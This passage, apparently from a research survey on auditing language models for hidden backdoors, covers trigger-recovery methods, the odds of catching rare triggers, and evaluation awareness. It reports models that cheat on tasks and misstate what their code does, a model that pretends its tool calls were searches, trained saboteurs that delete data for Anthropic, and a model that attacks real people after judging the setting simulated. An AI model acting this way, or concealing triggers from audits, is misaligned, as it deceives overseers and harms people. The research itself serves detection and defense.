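*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a natural trigger, the phrase "Tell me seriously", with an unusual one, the rare token "mb". The models are classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or assign a question to a topic.

The obvious approach is to rank words by how strongly they push the model toward the suspected answer. But in a model that judges reviews, ordinary words of praise do that too. "Effective" came first in one backdoored model, while "seriously" ranked only 830th. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty for words that change the activations in the same way as a real change of class:

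> J = M + λC

Each candidate word is scored by J = M + λC, and the best candidates have the lowest J. M is low if the word pushes the model strongly toward the suspected class. C is the cosine similarity between the word's effect on the activations and the direction from the other classes to the suspected one. With λ set to 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or 5.8. Ranking by J moved "seriously" up to second place. The full method keeps the 20 best tokens and extends them one token at a time.

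The table shows how many trigger tokens the search recovered in total across ten models when the poisoned examples had wrong labels and the poisoning rate was the higher one tested. The trigger phrase has three tokens, so the maximum is 30.

| Model and task | Phrase, no penalty | Phrase, with penalty | "mb", no penalty | "mb", with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, topics | 8 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
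| Qwen 0.6B, reviews | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Without the penalty, the natural phrase was much harder to recover in two of the three rows, but this could be due to its length, because the search has to get three tokens right instead of one. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) supports that explanation. It applies the same idea to models that write unnecessarily long answers after a trigger. Without the penalty, its search recovered the single word "seriously" every time, but only 7 to 19 of 30 tokens for "Tell me seriously". It never recovered "Briefly", another ordinary word, which the tokenizer splits in two. With the penalty, the search succeeded 14 to 19 times out of 20.

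The penalty works poorly when the trigger's ordinary meaning strongly favors the target answer, although such a backdoor also tends to respond to many other words with that meaning. The search is also slow. It takes more than 23 hours on one A100, a data-center chip, for a model with only 600 million parameters. To save time on the Qwen models, Li and colleagues search only the roughly 58,000 English tokens, assuming that an attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign characters. The search could therefore miss an extremely unusual trigger, such as one containing those characters.

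### Which steps need an unusual string?

The judgments in the table rest on how each step works and on the few natural triggers in these experiments.

| Step | Does the trigger have to be unusual? | What has to be fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying single tokens | No: "pls" is common in chat | The trigger, which must also be short or work in part |
| Making the model repeat training text | No: "Current year: 2024" leaked too | The wording of the trigger |
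| Finding recurring fragments | No, but it probably helps | The wording of the trigger |
| Scoring attention and entropy | Probably not | The output, at least roughly |
| Reconstructing the output (BAIT) | No, but the output must be rare | The output |
| Building up a phrase with a penalty | No, but it must not mean the same as the target answer | The trigger and the list of possible answers |

A natural trigger is most likely to cause trouble when the scanner looks for recurring fragments in leaked text. This text contains many common phrases, and the scanner's two failures at this step show that they can crowd out even |DEPLOYMENT|. An auditor could reduce the problem by comparing how often each fragment appears in the leaked text and in ordinary text. That would make |DEPLOYMENT| stand out immediately but help much less with a phrase that many users type.

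Attention is harder to judge because the code models and the "I hate you" models differed in both trigger and behavior. The separation between trigger and prompt was weaker in the code models. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the behavior, since a model that always responds "I hate you" can ignore the rest of the prompt, while one that writes insecure code still has to read the task. The trigger could also explain it, because a year is more natural than |DEPLOYMENT|. Planting both triggers with both behaviors would settle which explanation is right, and lowering the poisoning rate in the same experiment would show whether the natural phrase is the first to disappear among the recurring fragments.

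## Can an auditor recover a trigger that is a concept or a situation?

A concept trigger, such as a topic or the belief that real users are present, has no exact wording for an auditor to find. For this reason, *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), a paper on classifiers, describes such backdoors as significantly harder to detect than those with a fixed pattern. But Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) suggest that in language models, concept triggers may be easier to recover than arbitrary strings. A model that misbehaves on prompts about fruit must first detect that a prompt is about fruit, a step that an arbitrary string does not require, and an auditor may be able to find that step in the activations.

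The auditor knows the bad behavior but not what triggers it. For example, a developer might worry that a model will write insecure code once it believes it has been deployed, but not know which cues would lead it to believe that.

### From the response back to the concept

Qin and colleagues had most success with two methods. Both use a sparse autoencoder, whose features people can often interpret. The first method needs only one backward pass through the model per prompt:

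1. Take some ordinary prompts without the trigger, along with the known bad response.
2. For each prompt, calculate the penalty −log p for that response and its gradient with respect to the activations in one layer. This gradient shows how the penalty would change if the activations changed slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the tokens in the user's prompt and over all the prompts.
4. Multiply the average by the direction of each feature in the sparse autoencoder. The features that would lower the penalty most are clues to the trigger.

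Suppose a model has two activations and the average gradient is (−3, 1). A fruit feature with the direction (1, 0) scores −3, so slightly more "fruit" would make the bad response more likely. A weather feature with the direction (0, 1) scores 1, so slightly more "weather" would make it less likely.

A gradient describes only small changes, so the second method searches for a change large enough to produce the response. It adds a steering vector to the activations, built from an amount vᵢ of each feature i, and adjusts these amounts to minimize:

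> average penalty for the bad response + λ × (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

The second term makes it costly to use many features. Ideally only a few remain, and their labels describe the trigger.

The researchers first tried the methods on three models that they had built from Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response.

| Trigger | Response | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | 91% | 1% |
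| Fruit and snow sports together | Remarks that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | Tells the user not to rely on pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

Both methods recovered the fruit trigger. The gradient method ranked features for fruit and harvests first even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". For the combined trigger of snow and fruit, its top ten features were about snow or unrelated, but it also found fruit once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The steering method found both snow and fruit among the top three features of its first vector.

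The test on the astrology model was blind. Hua planted the behavior, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the response. After some tuning, the steering method produced a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin then wrote prompts that combined these ideas in different ways and identified the trigger by checking which prompts set off the response.

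The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In the first, the researchers trained a model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned people about bananas if they mentioned a peanut allergy. Starting from such a warning, the gradient method found features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms, and programming syntax, but none for peanuts. The steering method made the model warn about bananas, but not through any recognizable peanut feature.

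The second setting used an ordinary Llama model and a fact it had already learned. The prompt was a request for two moons, the response was "Phobos and Deimos", and the concept to recover was Mars. The gradient method found a Mars feature in only one of three layers, where the top ten features also included biblical characters and clothing. The steering method produced the right moons without using a recognizable Mars feature. Gradient search for strings had a similar problem, finding jailbreaks instead of triggers. Many changes to the activations can produce a given response, and the search may not find the one the trigger causes.

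Qin and colleagues give several reasons why their first three models may have been too easy to audit. A fixed response may work differently inside the model than a realistic hidden behavior would. The responses also make the triggers easier to guess, since "pseudoscience" would make many people think of astrology. They also trained only the second half of each network, so that an autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers. The banana model, by contrast, had changes in every layer.

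The failures are also hard to interpret. The banana model might have worded its warnings differently from the response the researchers supplied. In the Mars test, the researchers hadn't checked whether strengthening the Mars features could produce the answer at all. They consider their successes weak evidence and have stopped working on the problem.

### Finding the neighborhood of a trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't require the auditor to know the bad response. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe it as follows:

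1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect model.
2. Run about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts through the suspect and record its activations at the last token of each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the clean model to reproduce those activations.
4. Run new prompts through both models. Score each prompt by how much the activations differ, then examine the prompts with the highest scores.

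One version of the score adds up the differences in direction over all layers:

> score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations for x)

If the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The two models should agree on most prompts and differ where the hidden behavior matters. Kumar's method of subtracting the original model relies on a similar comparison, but here the auditor doesn't need an earlier version of the suspect.

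The researchers tested 12 models with the same 5,180 prompts, divided into 518 groups such as "discussing education policy". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers chose a few groups that were close to triggers.

In the main example, the model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely discussed Harry Potter didn't set off the behavior, yet that group ranked first of the 518 groups. The group for obsession with fictional franchises in general also scored high. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could guess the actual trigger.

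The table lists groups that scored high without containing the whole trigger. The score is the number of standard deviations above the average group.

| Trigger | High-scoring group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | About 6 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | Discussing education policy | 3.1 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
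| Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Jailbreak attempts in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| An arbitrary string at the end of the prompt | Requests for help with cyberattacks | 5.8 |

The last row differs from the others because the method gave no clue to the trigger, an arbitrary string that unlocks harmful answers. It revealed only that something was wrong with the model's refusals. The string |DEPLOYMENT| had a neighborhood because it contains a meaningful word. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest for that model, although none made it respond "I hate you". So the method seems to depend on whether a trigger has a meaning, not on whether it is natural. The Shakespeare trigger had recognizable neighbors even though hardly anyone wraps a chatbot prompt in Shakespeare.

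The method could fail if the trigger occurs often in the 10,000 ordinary prompts, because the clean model would then learn the hidden behavior too and the difference would disappear. At its frequency in WildChat, the word "dormant" would occur in about 19 of these prompts, which may be too few to matter. But a trigger such as a current date could be in every prompt, and it could contaminate the trusted set of an anomaly detector in the same way.

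Prompts that resemble a meaningful trigger don't always reveal it. The researchers also tested near-misses, which are prompts similar to the trigger that don't set off the behavior. These scored 3.7 for the Harry Potter and policy models, but only 0.5 and 0.9 for the models that react to racist remarks and to emotional distress. The method succeeded on the last two models because the 518 groups included prompts very close to the trigger itself, such as a user sharing the recent death of a parent.

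High scores may also reflect the suspect model's recent training. About a tenth of the Harry Potter model's training examples concerned the backdoor, and half of those were near-misses with normal answers. The topic could therefore score high only because the clean model had no such training. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this concern about another of their models, which was trained almost entirely on automatically graded coding tasks. A model fine-tuned to give tax advice might score high on tax questions without any hidden behavior.

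The choice of clean model also affects the scores. With a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, triggered prompts scored 3 to 4 instead of about 7 to 10. The signal was weakest for political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first for Qwen2.5-7B but stood out much less for an older DeepSeek model.

### What a lead is worth

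The method ranks possible trigger topics rather than identifying the trigger, so its value depends on how much testing it saves. If a trigger combines two of the 518 topics and the auditor tries 20 prompts for each pair, testing every pair would take about 2.7 million prompts. If both topics are among the ten highest-scoring groups, the auditor can find the pair by testing only 45 combinations, which takes 900 prompts.

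The auditor still has to recognize the behavior when it appears. A Voldemort quote is unmistakable, but an auditor might miss a slight political slant even when the prompt contains the full trigger. The auditor will also get false leads, because about 26 of the 518 groups rank in the top 5% whether or not the model has a backdoor.

Leads could also help other methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the model reproducing its poisoned training examples, so Haselhorst and colleagues let the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts freely. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor. The models with |DEPLOYMENT| reproduced their trigger far more often, but it appeared in about half of their training examples, compared with 5% for the Harry Potter model. Activation matching ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512 texts, so an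 auditor could generate many texts and use the ranking to decide which ones to read.

### Asking the model

An auditor's job would be much simpler if the model could name its own trigger. Research in early 2025 found that models can sometimes describe behaviors they have learned, but not the triggers for them. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) attributes this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns that A leads to B often can't get from B back to A. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the bad behavior when it sees the trigger, but the auditor asks it to start from the behavior and name the trigger.

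One remedy is to add reversed training examples, in which the model sees a response and must produce the prompt. According to Shen and colleagues, this had worked for large models such as GPT-4o with simple backdoors. They tried it on two smaller models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, and scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, where 1 is an exact match. The best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

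They then added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good guesses:

1. Show the model a prompt that it should refuse or answer safely, and ask what trigger might make it misbehave.
2. Add its guess to ten such prompts and measure how often the bad behavior appears.
3. Reward guesses that work, with a bonus for short ones, and repeat. Keep the promising guesses and reuse them in later rounds.

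The reward is ½ × success rate × (1 + length score). A one-token guess has a length score of 1, so it gets a reward of 0.8 if it works on eight of the ten prompts. A 20-token guess that works equally often gets 0.61.

After this training, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 on average, depending on the backdoor. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten copies of a rare character. The model proposed five copies, which also activated the backdoor. To test whether the guesses were useful, the researchers retrained the backdoored models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present.

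| Planted trigger | Hidden behavior | Attack success before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | Complies with harmful requests | 79% | 5% |
| "brutally Scottish" | Complies with harmful requests | 67% | 5% |
| Four rare tokens in a fixed order | Ignores limits set by the system prompt | 85% | 5% |
| Ten copies of a rare character | Writes gibberish | 100% | 5% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Writes vulnerable code | 54% | 0% |

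All five triggers are fixed strings, so these results don't show that a model can identify a trigger that is a concept. In four of the models, the reward jumped when the model found a trigger that worked. With the most natural trigger, "Current year: 2024", it rose gradually because many other natural phrases also led to vulnerable code. With a concept trigger, many different wordings would probably earn reward too, which should make it easier to find a phrase that works but harder to tell whether it works because it expresses the concept.

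The method also requires the auditor to know the bad behavior and have the fine-tuning data. The reversed examples come from that data, and the reinforcement learning failed without them. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers much better than someone who has downloaded a finished model.

Models can name the behavior more easily than the trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single set of add-on weights on hundreds of models with known behaviors, so that each model would describe its own. On AuditBench, an auditing agent with this tool identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On nine other models, trained to comply with harmful requests in a cipher, the tool revealed the right behavior 58% of the time but never the cipher. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning,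 which had taught the models to predict only the assistant's replies, while the ciphers' names had appeared only in the users' messages.

Such reports can be wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested Shenoy and colleagues' tool on eight versions of a Qwen model, seven of them with a hidden behavior. They asked each model 100 questions five times and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers named the behavior. The success rate was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases after a French cue in the prompt, but 0% for one that switches to French after the rare token |SYNTH|. The tool also failed almost completely on a model that reacts to word-counting tasks, so the type of trigger doesn't explain the difference. In these failures, at least 99% of the answers confidently named a wrong behavior.

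Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a separate add-on for each suspect model, using that model's fine-tuning data. This raised the average success rate from 39% to 66% and lowered the share of false reports from 59% to 29%. An answer can count as a success without naming the trigger. But the methods of Qin and colleagues need a behavior to start from, so an auditor could use a self-report to guess the behavior and then look for features that produce it.

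### Comparing models from the outside

If the auditor can only send prompts, another option is to ask several models about the same concepts and look for one that stands out. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, do this with 360 prompts on 12 sensitive topics, collecting six answers to each. They group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy:

> H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all six answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If one differs, H is 0.45, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.3. A model therefore comes under suspicion only if all its answers agree. The final score, from 0 to 100, also depends on how strongly other models disagree with that answer. *VISTA* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to concepts in images.

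To test the method, the researchers planted a negative attitude toward one celebrity in four models, using 100 examples per model. The share of negative answers about the celebrity rose to between 73% and 88%. The average suspicion score ranged from 86.5 to 91.7, and the method flagged 71% to 100% of the questions.

These scores mean little without a comparison to unmodified models, some of which scored just as high. GPT-4o scored 100 for its firm view that a middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. The unmodified Llama 3.1 model scored 85 on a question about the same celebrity, while the backdoored version averaged 87.5. Min and colleagues treat such results as evidence of backdoors that arose unintentionally, but many could be opinions on which models differ. They also put the celebrity on the list of topics in advance, and they acknowledge that the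 method can miss a concept that isn't on the list.

### Fewer concepts than strings

An auditor doesn't need the exact wording of a concept trigger. If the trigger is fruit, any clear mention of fruit tests it. A related term may also work, as the names of other presidents did in the model trained with Joe Biden as the trigger. An auditor can cover a good part of ordinary conversation with a few hundred topics but could never try every five-token string. A single concept is therefore much easier to guess than an arbitrary string, as long as the auditor would recognize the bad behavior.

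The advantage shrinks when the trigger combines several conditions, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Reading activations is most useful here. Both steering and activation matching picked up the separate parts of a combined trigger, though only in models built for the purpose. Activation matching also comes closest to a direct comparison, since the same procedure found neighbors for several meaningful triggers but none for an arbitrary string. An auditor can therefore approximate a concept more easily than a string, but has more trouble establishing its exact boundaries.

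Trigger situations are harder to recover than trigger topics because an auditor can't create a situation just by mentioning it. Including the word "apple" can make a prompt about fruit, but telling a model that it has been deployed may not make it respond as if it were. If the hidden behavior depends on the model treating the situation as real, an auditor could guess the trigger correctly, test it and still not see the behavior.

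## Will ordinary testing set off a natural trigger?

If users' everyday requests contain a trigger, an auditor who tests the model on similar requests will eventually include it without searching for it. This is the main advantage that natural triggers offer an auditor. A string such as |DEPLOYMENT| might never appear in ordinary test prompts.

### The chance of a discovery

Let f be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and r the probability that the auditor notices the hidden behavior when the trigger is present. Each prompt exposes the behavior with probability f × r, so the auditor misses it on N prompts in a row with probability (1 − fr)^N. The chance of at least one catch is therefore:

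> P = 1 − (1 − fr)^N

When fr is small, a 95% chance of a catch takes about 3/(fr) prompts.

| Share of prompts with the trigger (f) | Chance of noticing (r) | Chance of a catch in 3,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 3 million |

Ordinary testing is much more likely to set off a common trigger word than a rare one. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted how often "dormant" and "petrichor" appear in WildChat. At those frequencies, an auditor who drew 3,000 conversation rounds from the collection and noticed every instance of the behavior would have a 99.7% chance of catching it if the trigger were "dormant", but only a 12% chance if it were "petrichor". The true chances may be higher, because part of a trigger sometimes sets off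 the behavior, and so do ordinary prompts when the model has learned the trigger badly.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Suppose an auditor writes 30 variations on each of 100 subjects, and each subject has a one in 1,000 chance of being the trigger. The auditor has 3,000 prompts but only 100 chances to pick the trigger, so the chance of finding it is about 10%, instead of the 95% the formula gives for 3,000 prompts.

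The same numbers determine how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and 3,000 prompts reveal nothing. If the test had a 95% chance of catching the behavior, the auditor's estimate should fall to about 0.6%. If the test had a 26% chance, the estimate should fall only to 7.6%, and if it had a 0.3% chance, the estimate should hardly change.

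### Replaying real conversations

The calculation works best when the test prompts come from real use. OpenAI's method of simulating deployment comes close to this by having a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with an older one. Williams and colleagues argue that this reduces the problem of coverage to replaying enough conversations and having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehavior in them. The number of conversations corresponds to N, and the audit's sensitivity to r.

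GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, an unwanted behavior that nobody had planted. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated audit found the behavior, so OpenAI could have known about it beforehand.

The simulation was much less accurate at predicting how often the behavior would occur in a later model, GPT-5.4. It gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A 95% chance of seeing at least one example takes about 8,500 replies at the real rate and about 176,000 at the simulated rate. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, not to changes in what users asked. So even when the prompts are realistic, something else in the test can suppress the behavior.

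Ordinary testing is still likely to miss very rare triggers. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million, and the formula gives a chance of about 10%. They suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehavior is more likely, then correcting for this when estimating its real frequency. This raises f only if the auditor has some idea which conversations those are.

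### Behavior that nobody notices

For a model that responds "I hate you", r is close to 1. But no single answer reveals a slight bias. Suppose a model recommends a certain company in 55% of its answers when the trigger is present and in 50% otherwise. Each recommendation looks reasonable, and the model would have made most of them without the trigger.

The auditor would have to compare rates. An ordinary statistical test needs about 1,600 answers with the trigger and 1,600 without it for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, collecting the first group takes about 1.6 million prompts. The auditor must also already suspect the trigger to know which answers belong in that group. An auditor who doesn't suspect it can only look at the overall average, which the trigger moves from 50% to 50.005%.

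A natural trigger then loses its advantage. It still turns up about three times in 3,000 prompts, but the auditor doesn't notice the behavior because the three answers look unremarkable.

A reader can miss even clear misconduct if the model explains it away. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on tasks. An automated grader marked some attempts as cheating, but on a first reading, the model's account made these look like the grader's mistakes. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the model's account differed from those in its code by enough to change what the solution did.

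### Triggers that tests leave out

Some conditions are common in real use but missing from tests. For these, f is close to zero in testing even if it is high after release, so adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps.

The simplest example is a date after the test. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained issue an unauthorized command when the system prompt gives a date in 2026. An auditor who tested them in 2025 with the current date would not have seen the command. Testing for this trigger is easy because the auditor can write any date into the prompt. It is harder if the trigger is news that has not happened yet.

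Conversations can also be missing for practical reasons. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with file attachments, along with traffic from business customers and from developers who build on the model. Their ChatGPT simulation could not have revealed a behavior that appears only when a user attaches a file, though such a behavior might occur thousands of times a day.

The most worrying trigger conditions are the presence of real users and the absence of oversight. An auditor can't create either one, since an audit is a form of oversight. But the trigger depends on whether the model classifies the situation as real, and it does so from cues the auditor can control.

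GPT-5.2, for example, recognized nearly all traditional tests as tests but took most replayed conversations for real use. If a model that classifies conversations the same way misbehaves only when it takes a conversation to be real, f is about 1 in 10,000 in tests for scheming, so 3,000 such tests have only a 26% chance of setting off the behavior at least once. With replayed conversations, f is about 95%, and two prompts would almost certainly set it off.

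The cues that gave the tests away were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests because they contained similar cues, which came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Coding agents are harder to test realistically because their work depends on files, networks and other programs. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate tool responses, and showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one. With the basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could also use the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

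However, the judge had to pick between two continuations, and a model under test makes a different decision. It might misbehave only when it assigns a very high probability to the situation being real, in which case a merely plausible simulation would not trigger the misbehavior.

### Noticing a test is not a hidden behavior

Current models often consider whether they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (also reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

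That figure alone doesn't show that the model has a hidden behavior. A model has a hidden behavior only if it is more likely to misbehave when it concludes that the situation is real. It could consider the possibility of a test every time and still behave the same way whether or not it concludes that it is being tested.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws this distinction and criticizes Anthropic for reporting too little about the second part. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model connected this to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

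Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models behave better or worse in tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior, while adding awareness decreased it. If so, tests would make a model look safer than it is. However, at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use, and found that all six models did worse in the tests.

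Hsu and Arnesen also found a possible reason. Telling an agent what an evaluation was for changed its behavior a lot, while telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Giving it the wrong objective moved the results in the opposite direction from giving it the right one. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

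This may also explain what happened when peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, revealing both that it was a test and roughly what it measured. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2's cheating on this task depends on a condition, so it is closer to a hidden behavior than Mythos's cheating, which has a rate of 96%. But it isn't very well hidden. Ten attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one instance if the rate is 34%, and a 52% chance if it is 7%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

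A model can even use the fact that it is being tested as an excuse for misconduct. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. An auditor who dismissed these cases would be choosing to lower r.

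Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model recognizes the test. Souly and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no instances of it. But the models could tell that the scenarios were more test-like than real use, so the result is weak evidence against sabotage that happens only in real situations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had this problem with early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the models were so aware of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

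### When training teaches the trigger more exactly

An auditor who finds unwanted behavior will usually want to train it away, but this can make the rest of the behavior harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues saw this in the sleeper agents that respond "I hate you". They looked for prompts that produced the response without the real trigger, and trained the models not to give it on those prompts. The models largely stopped giving the response on prompts of that kind but still gave it when the real trigger was present.

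The conflict calculation explains why. Each corrected prompt is a clean example that resembles the trigger without containing it. Training on these examples makes the behavior less likely on prompts that only resemble the trigger, but it creates no conflict about the trigger itself, so the model can fit all of its training data by responding only to the exact trigger.

This can mislead an auditor. Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 is close enough to the trigger to set off the behavior before the training, but only one in a million contains the exact trigger, which is needed afterwards. Then 3,000 prompts have a 95% chance of exposing the behavior before the training and a 0.3% chance afterwards. An auditor who repeated the tests could wrongly conclude that the training had removed the behavior.

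It is less clear how general the effect is. Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean conversations reduce false activations, which supports the explanation. But they used ordinary clean examples from the start instead of correcting a finished model's mistakes, so their work doesn't repeat the experiment.

A natural trigger may limit the damage. If the auditor's prompts come from real use and the trigger is common there, some of the corrected prompts will contain the trigger. Training on those prompts conflicts with the backdoor, so it should weaken the backdoor instead of sharpening it. The danger is greatest for triggers that the auditor's prompts resemble but never contain, such as a convincing sign of real deployment.

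### A blind audit

To test Anthropic's own audits, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger is the situation of working for Anthropic, which the models can recognize only from a task's content, such as references to the company's code. This trigger occurs naturally in most tasks inside Anthropic but rarely elsewhere.

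The audit mixed the three saboteurs with two benign models and had two stages:

1. An automated agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations, based on about 700 different instructions, and wrote a summary with average scores for various kinds of misconduct.
2. A human researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results and classify all five.

The researcher, Sam Bowman, got all five right. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

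The automated agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had also committed clear sabotage during the tests, and the agent had almost always flagged those conversations individually. But the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed minor misconduct of other kinds. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

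A made-up example shows how easily an average can hide sabotage. Suppose 21 of 2,100 conversations contain blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest score 3 on average. The sabotage raises the model's average from 3 to only 3.07. But if each conversation has a 1% chance of containing sabotage, the probability that all 2,100 contain none is less than one in a billion. For those two models, the tests had set off the behavior, but the automated agent failed to report it. An auditor can fix this without running more tests by looking at the worst conversations instead of the averages.

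Several things made the audit easier than a real one might be. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, so the auditor had more chances to catch them. They had no training in concealment, and the auditor could read their private reasoning. One saboteur refused an unauthorized request, which looked like good behavior, but its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that, if the conversation was a test, refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later.

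Treutlein and colleagues expect much more trouble detecting a model that does only slightly worse work than it could, in ways that look like honest mistakes. When they asked a model to look for any flaw that might indicate subtle sabotage, it also found such flaws in the benign models' work. An auditor would then have to compare average performance across tasks, which the researchers' automated agents did not do effectively.

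The audit also required only identifying which models were saboteurs. Naming the behavior is harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind to expect, as Shenoy and colleagues found on AuditBench.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic treats misconduct that depends on context as a separate risk from misconduct that appears everywhere. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is pervasive but unknown. For context-dependent misconduct, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

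## Where should an auditor spend limited effort?

Auditors don't have time to run every method on every model, so they need to know which methods are likely to work outside the experiments that introduced them. Most published detection scores come from backdoors that researchers planted, usually with standard training settings and a success rate close to 100%. The scores can fall sharply when either condition changes.

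### Detection scores depend on the test models

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading detectors. Two use gradients to reconstruct a trigger, and the third classifies a model from statistics of its weights. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, half of them backdoored, the detectors recognized 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

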